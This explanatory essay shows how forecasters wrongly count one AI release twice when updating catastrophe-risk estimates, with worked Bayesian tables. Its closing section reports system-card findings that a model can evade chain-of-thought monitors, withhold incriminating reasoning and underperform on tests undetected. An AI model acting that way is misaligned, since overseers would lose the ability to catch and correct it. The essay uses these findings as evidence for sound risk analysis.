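# Counting one AI development twice when estimating catastrophe risk

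## What does it mean to count one AI release twice?

People who study the dangers of advanced AI often express them as the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a loss about as large and permanent) within a given period. This probability is often called p(doom), or more plainly a risk estimate. Forecasters revise their risk estimates when a company releases a new model, and many also revise the date at which they expect artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI differ, but it roughly means an AI system about as capable as people across most intellectual work. An earlier AGI date raises the risk estimate because it leaves less time to make such systems safe. Double counting means letting one piece of evidence change an estimate twice, as though it were two pieces. A forecaster double counts an AI release by raising the risk estimate once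 because the release moved the AGI date and again because of the release itself.

An invented forecaster might reason like this:

> My median date for AGI was about 2050, and I put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 50%. This month's model does things I did not expect for years, so my median is now about 2036. That leaves less time for safety work, so I raised my risk estimate to 54%. I have also spent a week with the model, and its abilities are frightening, so I now put the risk at about 70%.

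Most of this reasoning is sound. The model arrived early, so the forecaster moved the median date from 2050 to 2036, and the nearer date makes catastrophe somewhat more likely. The mistake is in the last step, which raises the probability from 54% to 70% and roughly doubles the odds. The forecaster takes that step because the model's capabilities are frightening, but those capabilities are also why the median moved. The original 50% already assumed that future machines would be more capable than this one, so the early arrival of a less capable model is evidence about timing. Unless the model also provided evidence of a danger the forecaster had not assumed, such as a greater readiness to deceive its developers, the 16-point increase counts the same evidence twice.

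### The probabilities involved

In this kind of forecasting, a probability measures how strongly someone believes a claim, such as 50% for a fair coin landing heads. A conditional probability measures how strongly they believe it when they suppose that another claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives the example of a randomly chosen American alive at the start of 2000. That person had a 0.87% chance of dying that year, but the chance was 8.2% supposing that the person was 75 or older.

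Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a racehorse with odds of 7 to 5 of winning has a 7 in 12 chance. They are convenient because you can update them on new evidence by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and evidence*, give the rule in words for use in court: posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

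Arbital's online tutorial *Introduction to Bayes' rule* works through an update using an imaginary disease. One student in five is sick, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. A test strip turns black for 90% of sick students and 30% of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 3 to 4, or a 43% chance, that a student with a black strip is sick. Counting students gives the same answer, since 18 sick and 24 healthy students out of 100 would have black strips, and 18 out of 42 is 43%.

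Now suppose the nurse writes down 43%, looks at the strip again, notices how black it is, and multiplies by 3 once more. The odds become 9 to 4, or 69%. A second test whose errors were unrelated to those of the first would have justified that figure, but the nurse has only looked at the same strip twice. Gebharter and Sikorski (2026), in *The relevance principle from a causal perspective*, a paper on forensic evidence, define the double-counting fallacy as considering a piece of evidence more than once for or against a hypothesis. The nurse's arithmetic is correct at each step, but the second multiplier is wrong. As Mortera and Dawid point out, when evidence arrives partway through a case, the probabilities in the rule must be conditional on whatever the reasoner has already used. Given that the strip is black, the chance of seeing a black strip on looking again is the same for the sick and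 the healthy, so the correct multiplier is 1 and the estimate stays at 43%.

Forecasting AI risk also requires a timeline and an estimate of conditional risk. A timeline is a person's set of probabilities for when AGI will arrive. If those are 25% by 2035 and 50% by 2050, the median date is 2050. Conditional risk is the probability of catastrophe if AGI arrives at a given date, for example 60% for 2030 and 45% for 2060.

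People do not always notice what conditional risk their own numbers imply. In a 2023 essay about worry that rises with each new AI model, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses himself as an example. He had earlier published a 5% risk of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then. Dividing 5% by 65% gives a risk of about 8% if such systems arrive. When he saw that figure, he thought it was too low, because he expected to be much more frightened than that when faced with machines that outdo people at science and strategy.

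### Two routes from a release to a risk estimate

An overall risk is the average of the conditional risks, weighted by how likely each condition is, a rule the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "mixing". In Carlsmith's example, someone gives an 80% chance that GPT-6, at the time a hypothetical model, will be "scary smart", and puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it is not. The overall risk is 0.8 × 50% plus 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, the 80% becomes 100% and the risk rises eight points to 50%. Raising the estimate further because the model is so scary would count the same fact twice, since the 50% was already the estimate for a scary smart GPT-6.

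The same rule works with AGI dates in place of GPT-6:

Risk = the sum, over all dates, of (probability that AGI arrives at that date) × (conditional risk at that date)

Any world in which AGI does not arrive within the period adds its own, usually small, term. A release can change either factor in each product, and each of the two routes corresponds to one factor.

The timeline route is the change in the risk estimate that comes only from the release changing the timeline. The probabilities of different AGI arrival dates shift, but the conditional risk for each date stays the same. A release raises the estimate by this route if the forecaster thinks early AGI is more dangerous than late AGI, or if some of the probability moves from after the end of the forecast period to within it.

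The direct route is the change in the risk estimate that the release would still justify if the forecaster already knew the date of AGI. Suppose a reliable source tells the forecaster, the day before the release, that AGI will arrive in 2036, and the forecaster adjusts the risk estimate accordingly. The new model comes out the next morning. If the estimate should now stay the same, the release contributes nothing through the direct route and matters only as evidence about the date. If the estimate should change, the release has changed the risk conditional on AGI arriving in 2036, and the forecaster should be able to explain why.

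Carlsmith relays an example from the researcher Katja Grace that shows how small a legitimate change in a risk estimate can be. A passenger on a river boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and knows that if there is no waterfall, a sign at the one-mile mark will say so. Any waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill, so the risk of death starts at 8%. When the boat passes the one-mile mark and there is no sign, the passenger knows there is a waterfall, and the risk rises to 10%. The missing sign is evidence about whether there is a waterfall, not about how big it is, much as an early release may be evidence about when AGI comes but not about how it behaves. A passenger who jumps to 50% must have learned something about the waterfall's size or held a different view of waterfalls all along.

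Engineers call a related problem data incest. *Dynamics of Information Diffusion and Social Sensing* (2014) describes it among people who exchange opinions, for instance on a restaurant review site. If someone's early opinion can reach a later point in the network by two distinct paths, it is counted twice there. One person can count an AI release twice without any network, once directly and once through a conclusion about AI timelines.

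Real estimates usually depend on more than when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be, so a year's news can affect them in more ways. The 2026 essay *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* assigns probabilities to eleven claims, any one of which would undercut the case for doom, beginning with "AGI isn't coming soon", and combines them into one figure. Over a year that figure rose from 37.5% to 42.2%. (The headline number rose from 3.38% to 17.42%, mostly because the method changed.) Better AI agents and breakthroughs in mathematics strengthened the author's belief that AGI was near. Cases of AI systems hacking into outside databases weakened the author's hope that intelligence brings moral goodness, but the alarm that followed such incidents made the author somewhat more confident that people would catch a rogue system in time. These adjustments seem sound, because how capable the systems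 are, how they behave and how people respond are different facts. If the author had lowered the probability of moral goodness simply because the agents had become so capable, the same gain in capability would have counted twice, first in the estimate of when AGI will arrive and again in the estimate of how it will behave.

### Two errors that resemble it

People can mistake several reports of one event for several events. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) tested this in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*. Participants guessed, for money, how many items an imaginary container held, using signals from four equally good computers. In one round the signals were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. One group saw those four numbers. The other group saw the 12 and then its average with each of the other signals: 10.5, 11 and 6. Participants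 could work out the original numbers from these averages, and the instructions explained how the computers had produced them. Treating the four messages as independent signals and averaging them gives 9.88, because the 12 is included in every one. On average, participants in this group treated the messages as partly independent and gave too much weight to the repeated signal.

A forecaster can make this mistake by reading five articles about one benchmark result and treating them as five separate pieces of evidence. Tracing the reports to their source prevents that, but it wouldn't help the forecaster with the 70%, who knew there was only one source. That forecaster counted the model twice when estimating risk, once directly and once through a conclusion drawn from it ("AGI by 2036").

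A forecaster can also treat an expected event as a surprise. *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses COVID-19 as an example. Someone who already thought a laboratory leak had a fair chance of starting a pandemic in any decade should not change their estimate much on learning that one did. With the essay's admittedly made-up numbers, the estimate rises from 20% to 27.5% per decade. For AI, Carlsmith shows that if a forecaster thought a model this impressive was more likely than not to appear, its appearance cannot justify doubling the risk estimate. The probability of catastrophe given that the model appears equals the probability of both divided by the probability that the model appears. The numerator cannot exceed the original risk, and the denominator is more than a half.

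This error concerns the size of an update, and a forecaster can make it while counting the evidence only once. It is also possible to update by the right amount and then count the same evidence again. In the invented case, the model did arrive earlier than expected, and the shift from 2050 to 2036 may have been exactly right, but the last step would still use the same abilities a second time.

### What follows from a doubled count

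The 70% looks better founded than it is because the forecaster can give two reasons for it, shorter timelines and alarming capabilities, and two reasons that agree are normally stronger evidence than one. *Removal of Data Incest in Multi-agent Social Learning in Social Networks* (2013), a study of how such loops distort what groups learn, reports that they lead to overconfidence. If the model's results turned out to come from a flawed test and its abilities were ordinary, the forecaster should go all the way back to 50%. A listener who believed the two reasons were separate findings would discard only the one about timelines and keep most of the increase.

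Double counting can make a risk estimate too low as well as too high. A disappointing model can push the median date later, which leaves more time for safety work and lowers the risk estimate. If the forecaster then lowers the estimate again because the model was not frightening, they count its weak abilities twice, since those abilities had already moved the date. The main example in Gebharter and Sikorski is also one of false reassurance. A fingerprint analyst finds a match between a murder suspect and the weapon, only just clear enough to report. Then a colleague mentions that the DNA did not match. DNA is the more reliable method, so the analyst defers to it and reports "no match" as well. The court now has two results in the suspect's favour, one of which largely repeats the other, and it acquits the suspect, who in the example is guilty. Had the analyst reported the prints alone, the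 court would have seen two experts disagree and might have asked for more tests.

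## How large is the error?

The error is the difference between the estimate a forecaster reaches by counting a release twice and the one they would reach by counting it once, correctly. Measuring it requires a figure for the correct update, and forecasters disagree about that figure because they disagree about how much danger an earlier AGI date adds.

### What a shorter timeline adds by itself

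The timeline route has two parts worth measuring separately. The deadline effect comes from AGI becoming more likely within the forecast period, and the preparation effect comes from having less time to make it safe.

The deadline effect is clear in a formula from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an analysis of AI's possible effects on growth and human survival. The formula uses four probabilities: that transformative AI arrives (p1), that AI then takes over (p2), that the AI in control is misaligned (p3), and that an aligned AI nevertheless resists correction (p4).

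p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

Both terms contain p1, the chance of arrival before the deadline, so the whole risk rises in proportion to it. If a release raises p1 from 60% to 75%, the risk rises by a quarter, even though nobody has learned anything about how AI will behave once it arrives.

A survey that followed a 2022 forecasting tournament shows how much a risk estimate can depend on whether advanced AI arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute had recruited 169 people for the tournament, including 80 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the survey's results. Among the 78 superforecasters in this comparison, the median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.225%. When they were asked to assume that AGI had arisen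 by 2070, the median was 1%, more than four times as high. It was also 1% if they assumed transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output was more than 15% above its previous record. Only about twenty experts answered, and their median rose from 2% to 6% for AGI and to 3% for transformative AI.

Most of the superforecasters' increase is probably the deadline effect. Assuming AGI by 2070 rules out worlds in which it comes after 2100 or never, where AI has little chance of killing everyone by 2100. It also leaves at least thirty years before the deadline in which things might go wrong. When the deadline was moved to 2200 and the assumption about AGI stayed the same, the superforecasters' median rose again, to 3%. The survey had no question comparing early AGI with late AGI, so the fourfold increase is weak evidence about the preparation effect.

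A release would also justify a much smaller change than the survey's assumption did, because no release makes AGI by 2070 certain. Suppose a forecaster holds both of the superforecasters' medians, a 0.225% risk of extinction by 2100 and a 1% risk if AGI arrives by 2070, and sees no risk by 2100 otherwise. That forecaster must put the probability of AGI by 2070 at 22.5%, since 22.5% of 1% is 0.225%. If a release raised that probability to 30%, the forecaster's estimate of extinction risk would rise to 0.3%.

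The simplest model of the preparation effect is a straight line. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) estimated a 50% chance that superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in almost every field, would cause an existential catastrophe if someone built it that year. He put the figure above the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% estimate for this century, because Ord had assumed a serious effort at prevention, and below 90%, his own guess for a world that had done no safety work. He guessed that each further year of research would lower the risk by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about fifty years. On that line, the risk is 36% if superintelligence arrives in 2036 and 22% if it arrives in 2050, so a release that brought the date forward from 2050 to 2036 would add 14 points. McAleese described both inputs as very uncertain, and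 he needed them only to the right order of magnitude.

### Reasons why delay might not help

Delay might improve safety less than this, or not at all. McAleese himself worried about a hardware overhang, a stock of cheap, powerful computers that builds up before anyone knows how to make superintelligence. The longer the stock builds up, the more groups can afford to try, including some too small to employ safety staff, and the harder it becomes to coordinate them. A war between great powers during the delay could also reduce the benefit of delay.

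Waiting also exposes people to other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence might prevent. McAleese put the risk from asteroids, nuclear war, climate change and similar threats at about 0.003% a year, about 1/300 of the yearly gain from safety research. The risk from new technologies was a more serious objection to waiting. Using Ord's figures, he added up engineered pandemics and other human-made risks and got about 8% for the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI. These dangers count towards total existential risk, but not towards a p(doom) that covers only AI.

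*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats the value of delay as unknown in an economic model of an AI company. In this model, state hazard is the danger of having a given AI system in use, and it builds up every month. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger system, and it depends on how far capabilities advance, however long that takes. If a company spreads the same advances over more months, state hazard rises and step hazard does not change. Slowing down therefore reduces the total only if safety research in the extra months removes more danger than the waiting adds, and nobody has measured how productive that research is.

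To put numbers on the model, Gan uses an example from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 proposal for regulating American AI companies. In that example, AI goes from automating all programming to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. Capping the risk each company may run lowers that chance to about 40%. Gan represents the cap as a 12-month pause at the start and asks how good safety research would have to be for the pause to lower the chance that much.

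The calculation uses cumulative hazard, which is the sum of the monthly hazards. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so a 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. Safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard in each month of the pause. After twelve months 35.6% would remain, which reduces 1.386 to 0.493. Waiting adds 0.018, and the total of 0.511 corresponds to a 40% chance of catastrophe.

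A year is worth 35 points in this example and one point in McAleese's model, but McAleese means any year of research before superintelligence exists, while the AI Futures Project means a year during the final acceleration. The AI Futures Project argues that time gained late in that period is worth the most, because haste is more dangerous by then and the AI systems are capable enough to help with safety. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, likewise expects moderate safety progress before AGI is available, then weeks or months of rapid progress once researchers can study the real system. He also lists ways a deliberate pause could backfire, such as coming so early that people are unwilling to pause again, or driving development towards less scrupulous groups.

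A release that brings AGI forward mainly shortens the period before AGI. If Bostrom is right about when safety progress happens, losing that time does less harm than losing the same amount at the end. A forecaster who thinks delay does more harm than good should even lower their risk estimate when AGI looks closer.

### A worked example

A forecaster who has written down a conditional risk for each arrival date can calculate the correct update exactly. Eli Lifland posted a table of such risks in September 2022 in *Forecasting thread*, an online discussion of how AI risk depends on timelines (elifland, 2022). He called his numbers exploratory, and they are no longer current. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, for which he now forecasts, reported that his expected date for AI good enough to replace a company's software engineers had moved more than a year closer in three months. The 2022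 table is still a useful illustration because it has all the numbers the calculation needs.

The table below uses Lifland's conditional risks and Lifland's arrival probabilities from before the release. The release is hypothetical. Its column shows how probable the release would be for each arrival date, relative to its probability if AGI arrived between 2040 and 2060.

| AGI arrives | Probability before the release | Conditional risk | Relative probability of the release | Probability after the release |
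|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 4 | 2.9% |
| 2025–30 | 8% | 60% | 4 | 23.5% |
| 2030–40 | 28% | 55% | 2 | 41.2% |
| 2040–60 | 25% | 50% | 1 | 18.4% |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 0.5 | 14.0% |

Multiplying each starting probability by its conditional risk and adding the results gives an overall risk of 50.45%, which matches Lifland's earlier estimate of about 50%. The conditional risks fall slowly from row to row because he doubted that extra time would help much. Of the roughly 50% chance that things go well, he assigned 10 percentage points to worlds where making AI safe is fairly easy, so timing hardly matters. He assigned another 20 to worlds where difficult technical work succeeds mostly without government help, and he thought more time would probably help in those worlds. He assigned the last 20 to worlds where governments and companies coordinate to slow down. He was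 unsure whether more time would help there, since the leaders of a later race might not care about safety at all.

Updating on the release means multiplying each starting probability by the relative probability of the release. The products are 0.04, 0.32, 0.56, 0.25 and 0.19, which add up to 1.36. Dividing each by 1.36 gives the last column of the table. With these new weights and the same conditional risks, the overall risk is 54.2%.

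If the last row ends in 2100 and the probability is spread evenly within each period, the invented forecaster's median date moves from 2050 to 2036, and the risk rises from about 50% to about 54%. The odds of catastrophe rise from 1.018 to 1.181, so the release has a likelihood ratio of 1.16 for catastrophe.

That ratio is small, even though the release was eight times as probable if AGI arrives before 2030 as if it arrives after 2060, because the arrival date is only weakly related to catastrophe in Lifland's table. Of the worlds that end in catastrophe, 11% have AGI before 2030 and 34% have it after 2060. Among the other worlds, the figures are 7% and 42%. The release's relative probability averages 1.46 across the catastrophe worlds and 1.26 across the others, and 1.46 divided by 1.26 is 1.16.

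### How the answer depends on the forecaster

The correct update would be larger if conditional risk fell faster as arrival dates got later. *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022), a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, gives risks of 50, 50, 28, 16 and 15% for almost the same five periods. These figures are not labelled as a community forecast, so they are best treated as one possible opinion. With these figures and Lifland's arrival probabilities, the same release raises the estimate of overall risk from 22.0% to 29.8%, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Someone who gave every arrival date the same conditional risk would have no reason to change their estimate of overall risk.

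Adding a deadline can matter even more. Lifland's table covers every possible arrival date, so the rise from 50.45% to 54.2% comes entirely from the preparation effect. Suppose the forecaster instead estimated the risk from AGI that arrives by 2060, leaving out the last row. The same release would raise that estimate from 33.4% to 47.9%. About 13 of those 14.5 points come from the rise in the chance of AGI by 2060, from 62% to 86%, and the rest come from the preparation effect. The release therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.8 for the risk from AGI by 2060. Nearly doubling the odds is correct for that risk but far too much for the risk from AGI at any date. A forecaster who applies the 2060 update to the estimate for any date will make a large error without counting anything twice.

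A conditional risk also differs from the effect of delaying AGI on purpose. In a reply to elifland, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said that his own conditional risks for late dates were higher than he had expected. He thought things would probably go well if people who expected slow progress were right about how AI develops. But his own timelines were short, so when he supposed that AGI arrived in 2042, he had to consider some strange scenarios. In one, a frightening accident in 2025 led to a successful ban on AI that lasted until North Korea built AGI fifteen years later. By then computing would be cheaper and progress after the breakthrough faster, so AGI could be more dangerous than in a world where it was just difficult to build.

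Kokotajlo's way of conditioning is the right one for updating on a release, because the forecaster needs to know how dangerous the worlds with a given AGI date are, whatever the reason for the date. Someone deciding whether to pause AI development needs to know instead how much the risk would change if the pause delayed AGI.

### The general formula

Let p be the probability of an arrival date before the release, r the conditional risk at that date, and l the probability of seeing the release if AGI arrives then. Only the proportions between the values of l matter, which is why the table could use 4, 2, 1 and 0.5. If the release affects the risk only through the timeline, then

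New risk = (sum of p × l × r over all dates) ÷ (sum of p × l over all dates)

In the example this is 0.7365 ÷ 1.36, or 54.2%. Subtracting the old risk and rearranging gives the size of the correct change:

Change in risk = (covariance of l and r) ÷ (average of l)

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, here weighted by the starting probabilities. It is 0.0504 in the example, and dividing by 1.36 gives 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points. The formula shows that an update through the timeline can be large only if the release is much more probable for some AGI dates than for others, and those dates are also the more dangerous ones. A release that is equally likely whenever AGI arrives has no effect on the estimate, however impressive it is.

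The first formula also limits how far news about timelines can move the estimate. The new risk is an average of the conditional risks, so it cannot be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. The highest in Lifland's table is 65%, and even a release that proved AGI would arrive before 2025 could not raise the estimate above that. The largest likelihood ratio possible through timelines alone is the odds at 65% divided by the starting odds. For someone who held these numbers, that is 1.857 ÷ 1.018, or 1.82, which is less than a doubling of the odds of catastrophe.

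The ceiling is approximate because each of Lifland's rows covers several years, and the risk in a row's first year may be somewhat above the figure for the whole row. The superforecasters' 1% is an average over every arrival date up to 2070, so the risk they would have assigned to AGI in 2030 could have been higher. The ceiling also changes as time passes. For anyone who accepts that AGI did not arrive before 2025, the first row no longer applies, and the highest remaining risk is 60%.

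### Counting the release again

After the correct update, the forecaster's estimate is 54.2%. If they multiply the odds by 1.16 again for the same release, the estimate becomes 57.8%. The error is 3.7 points, as large as the correct change.

People rarely double count so precisely. The invented forecaster had no figure of 1.16 to reuse and relied on a week of alarming experience with the model. Suppose that experience seems like enough evidence to double the odds. Multiplying 1.181 by 2 gives odds of 2.36, or 70.3%, and the error is now 16 points. An intuitive judgement like this can easily be too large, because the release was strong evidence about dates. It was several times as probable on some dates as on others, and a forecaster who applies that sense of strength directly to catastrophe skips the step that removes most of it.

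The 70.3% is above every conditional risk in the table, so no change in the timeline could have produced it. Anyone who reaches it must either have direct evidence of danger or no longer believe the conditional risks they wrote down. Reusing the 1.16 is harder to notice, because 57.8% is well below the highest conditional risk, and a release that shortened the timeline more could have produced the same figure without double counting.

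The error compounds if the forecaster returns to the release again, perhaps after reading a new commentary on it or seeing another demonstration. Each return multiplies the odds by the same amount:

Odds after counting the release n times = starting odds × (likelihood ratio)^n

The correct calculation uses n = 1, however often the forecaster thinks about the release. The next table compares the effect of counting one release repeatedly with the effect of separate releases, each as informative about the date as the first and independent of the others given the date.

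| Number of updates | One release, odds multiplied by 1.16 each time | Separate releases, each counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| 2 | 57.8% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 58.6% |
| 4 | 64.8% | 59.6% |
| 5 | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| 10 | 81.8% | 60.5% |

By the fifth update, reusing one release has raised the estimate above the ceiling, and with enough repetition the estimate would approach 100%. With separate releases, each one adds less than the one before. After many of them, the forecaster is almost sure that AGI will arrive before 2030. Since these releases are not evidence for either of the first two rows over the other, the risk settles at 60.6%, a weighted average of 65% and 60%. The ratio of 1.16 was correct only for the forecaster's timeline before the first release. For a second release like it, the correct ratio is 1.12, and later ratios are still closer to 1. Someone who raises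 the risk by the same amount for every new model will end up with too high an estimate, even if they count each model only once.

With the intuitive doubling, the estimate exceeds the ceiling after one unwarranted doubling, at 70.3%. A second raises it to 82.5%, and a third to 90.4%.

### How the starting estimate changes the error

The size of the error depends on the initial risk estimate. Doubling the odds has the largest effect near the middle of the scale, where it can raise an estimate by up to about 17 percentage points, from 41.4% to 58.6%. The invented forecaster, at 54%, was close to that maximum.

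Many people start from much lower estimates. Gan notes that the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, and that surveys of AI researchers have found medians of 5 to 10%. Wrongly doubling the odds turns 25% into 40% and 5% into 9.5%. The increase from 5% is only 4.5 percentage points, but it makes the risk look almost twice as large, which matters to anyone comparing AI with other dangers. For the superforecasters' 0.225%, the error would be less than a quarter of a percentage point but would still roughly double the estimate.

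### When the news is reassuring

Lifland's original table also gives the size of the error when a model disappoints. Suppose that, compared with the case where AGI arrives between 2040 and 2060, such a model is a quarter as probable if AGI arrives before 2030, half as probable if it arrives in the 2030s, and twice as probable if it arrives after 2060. These ratios are the inverses of the earlier ones. The probability that AGI arrives after 2060 then rises from 38% to 64.8%, and the overall risk falls from 50.45% to 47.6%, a likelihood ratio of 0.89.

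Multiplying the odds by 0.89 a second time gives 44.7%, which is below the lowest conditional risk in the table, 45%. Passing the highest risk in the table took five uses of the alarming release, but falling below the lowest took only two uses of the reassuring one, because Lifland's estimate began nearly 15 points below the highest and about 5 above the lowest. Halving the odds out of a general sense of relief, instead of multiplying by 0.89 again, gives 31.2%.

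A deadline changes this limit too. If the estimate covers only AGI that arrives by 2060, the lowest conditional risk is zero, because in some worlds AGI does not arrive in time. Correctly updating on the disappointing model then lowers the estimated risk from 33.4% to 18.4%, which cuts the odds by more than half.

Forecasters who double count bad news and good news equally will swing too far in both directions, but their errors may cancel over time. If they double count only the bad news, the errors accumulate. Suppose the alarming model comes out, followed by the disappointing one. The two cancel exactly as evidence about dates, so the forecaster's median should return to 2050 and the risk to 50.45%. A forecaster who counts the first model twice and the second once ends at 54.2%. After ten such pairs, the median is still 2050, but the risk estimate has reached 82%.

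## When may the same release change the risk estimate a second time?

A release justifies a second change in the risk estimate if it is evidence about catastrophe even after the forecaster has fixed the date of AGI. To measure that evidence, the forecaster can pick a date, such as 2036, and imagine the ways the world might go if AGI arrives then. Some of those worlds end in catastrophe and the rest do not. The conditional likelihood ratio compares how probable a finding is in each group:

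Conditional likelihood ratio = P(finding | catastrophe, AGI in 2036) ÷ P(finding | no catastrophe, AGI in 2036)

P stands for probability, and the bar means "supposing". Suppose a new model lies to the people testing it, and the forecaster would have expected such a model by now in 60% of the worlds with a catastrophe and 40% of the others. The ratio is then 1.5, and the estimate should rise. With 40% and 50%, the ratio is 0.8 and the estimate should fall. If the percentages are equal, the ratio is 1 and the release affects the estimate only through its effect on the date.

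When the ratio is 1, the date "screens off" the release from catastrophe, which means that someone who knows the date can learn nothing more about catastrophe from the release. Similarly, if a friend calls to say she left home half an hour late for a flight, you think she is more likely to miss it. Later you hear that she reached the airport at 9:10. Her late start no longer matters, because it could only make her miss the plane by delaying her arrival, and you now know when she arrived. If she had also told you that she couldn't find her passport, that would still worry you. In the same way, an impressive release affects the risk estimate only through what it implies about the date, so evidence that the model deceives its developers would still matter after you knew the date.

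*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, an essay about how people revise their beliefs about AI, explains that likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if the observations are independent under each hypothesis. A model's early arrival and its frightening abilities are not independent if the only hypotheses are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". Under either hypothesis, both are more common when AGI is near, so they tend to appear together. Including AGI's arrival date in each hypothesis removes that shared cause.

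If a forecaster already knows when AGI arrives, a new release can change their risk estimate only by the direct route. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with the claim that the AGI era had begun, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Anyone who accepts that claim can no longer raise their risk estimate on the grounds that a new model has brought AGI closer.

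### Adding direct evidence to the worked example

Direct evidence multiplies the odds that the forecaster reached by updating the timeline:

New odds = starting odds × ratio from the timeline × conditional likelihood ratio

With Lifland's table, the change in timeline alone raised the risk from 50.45% to 54.2%, or odds of 1.181. If the release also provides direct evidence of danger, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the odds become 1.77 and the risk 63.9%. If the direct evidence is reassuring, with a ratio of 0.8, the odds become 0.945 and the risk 48.6%, which is below the starting 50.45% even though the forecaster now expects AGI sooner.

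The hypothetical forecaster's jump to 70% would be correct if the direct evidence had a likelihood ratio of 2. To defend the jump, the forecaster would have to name something about the model that is twice as probable in worlds heading for catastrophe as in safe worlds with the same AGI date. Frightening abilities are not enough, because in both kinds of world, AGI in 2036 would require a very capable model by the time of this release.

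Multiplying the overall odds in one step assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the direct evidence is equally informative at every AGI date. Companies that build AGI in 2029 will probably use methods close to today's, so a habit of lying in today's models would matter a lot. By 2070 the methods may have changed completely. If the ratio is 1.5 for arrival before 2040 and 1 for later dates, and the arrival probabilities stay the same, the risk rises to 60.6% instead of 63.9%.

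The one-step calculation also makes the early dates slightly more probable, because they are more dangerous and so fit evidence of danger a little better. Applying 1.5 to each row of the table without changing the arrival probabilities gives 63.8%, so the shortcut introduces little error with these numbers.

### Sorting the findings in a system card

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's abilities, its behaviour in safety tests and the precautions around it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra mainly with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table sorts five of the card's findings by what they are evidence about.

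| Finding about Astra | Evidence about | Effect on risk at a fixed AGI date |
|---|---|---|
| It is the most capable model OpenAI has broadly deployed | Dates | None |
| It received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour | Danger | Lower |
| It is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, and can sometimes evade monitors | Danger | Higher |
| It resisted 99.79% of hidden malicious instructions in outside content, up from 96.23% | Danger | Slightly lower |
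| It is OpenAI's first model at the Critical level of cyber capability | Both | Uncertain |

A forecaster uses Astra's general capability only to update the timeline, by judging how probable the release would be given each possible AGI date.

The drop in flags is direct evidence because it concerns how the model behaves. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and counted the cases of misaligned behaviour. A forecaster who expected Astra to behave as badly as Sol, or worse, has a reason to lower their risk estimate for any given date.

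The finding about monitors has the opposite effect. Astra writes out its reasoning before it answers, in a chain of thought that OpenAI reads for signs of bad intentions. Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, and it can deliberately do badly on a test without being detected. OpenAI found most of this by instructing the model to evade its monitors, so the results are better evidence of what Astra could do than of what it tends to do. They still matter at a fixed date, because developers who cannot rely on their monitors are less likely to catch a dangerous system.

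Suppose a forecaster gives the weaker monitoring a ratio of 1.5 and the drop in flags a ratio of 0.8. Multiplying the odds of 1.181 by both ratios gives a risk of 58.6%. But the findings are related. If the flags depend partly on the model's written reasoning, a model that reveals less in that reasoning could attract fewer flags without behaving any better. If Astra hides its reasoning better, the forecaster might give the drop in flags a ratio of only 0.95, which would put the risk at 62.7%.

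*Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* gives a similar warning about research that follows a surprise. Someone whose theory of AI failed to predict that human feedback could control GPT-4 has a reason to doubt the theory. If researchers then show that cheaper ways of adjusting the model also work, the result is hardly a second surprise and should count for little. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) divides its measurements into fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Because different kinds of tests are less likely to share a fault, agreement among these would be stronger evidence than agreement among three similar fixed tests.

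Some releases provide almost no evidence for changing either the timeline or the estimate of risk at a fixed date. In July 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, was comparable to Claude Mythos 5 at AI research, and had no new concerning alignment properties. A forecaster who had already accounted for those two models would have little reason to change either estimate.

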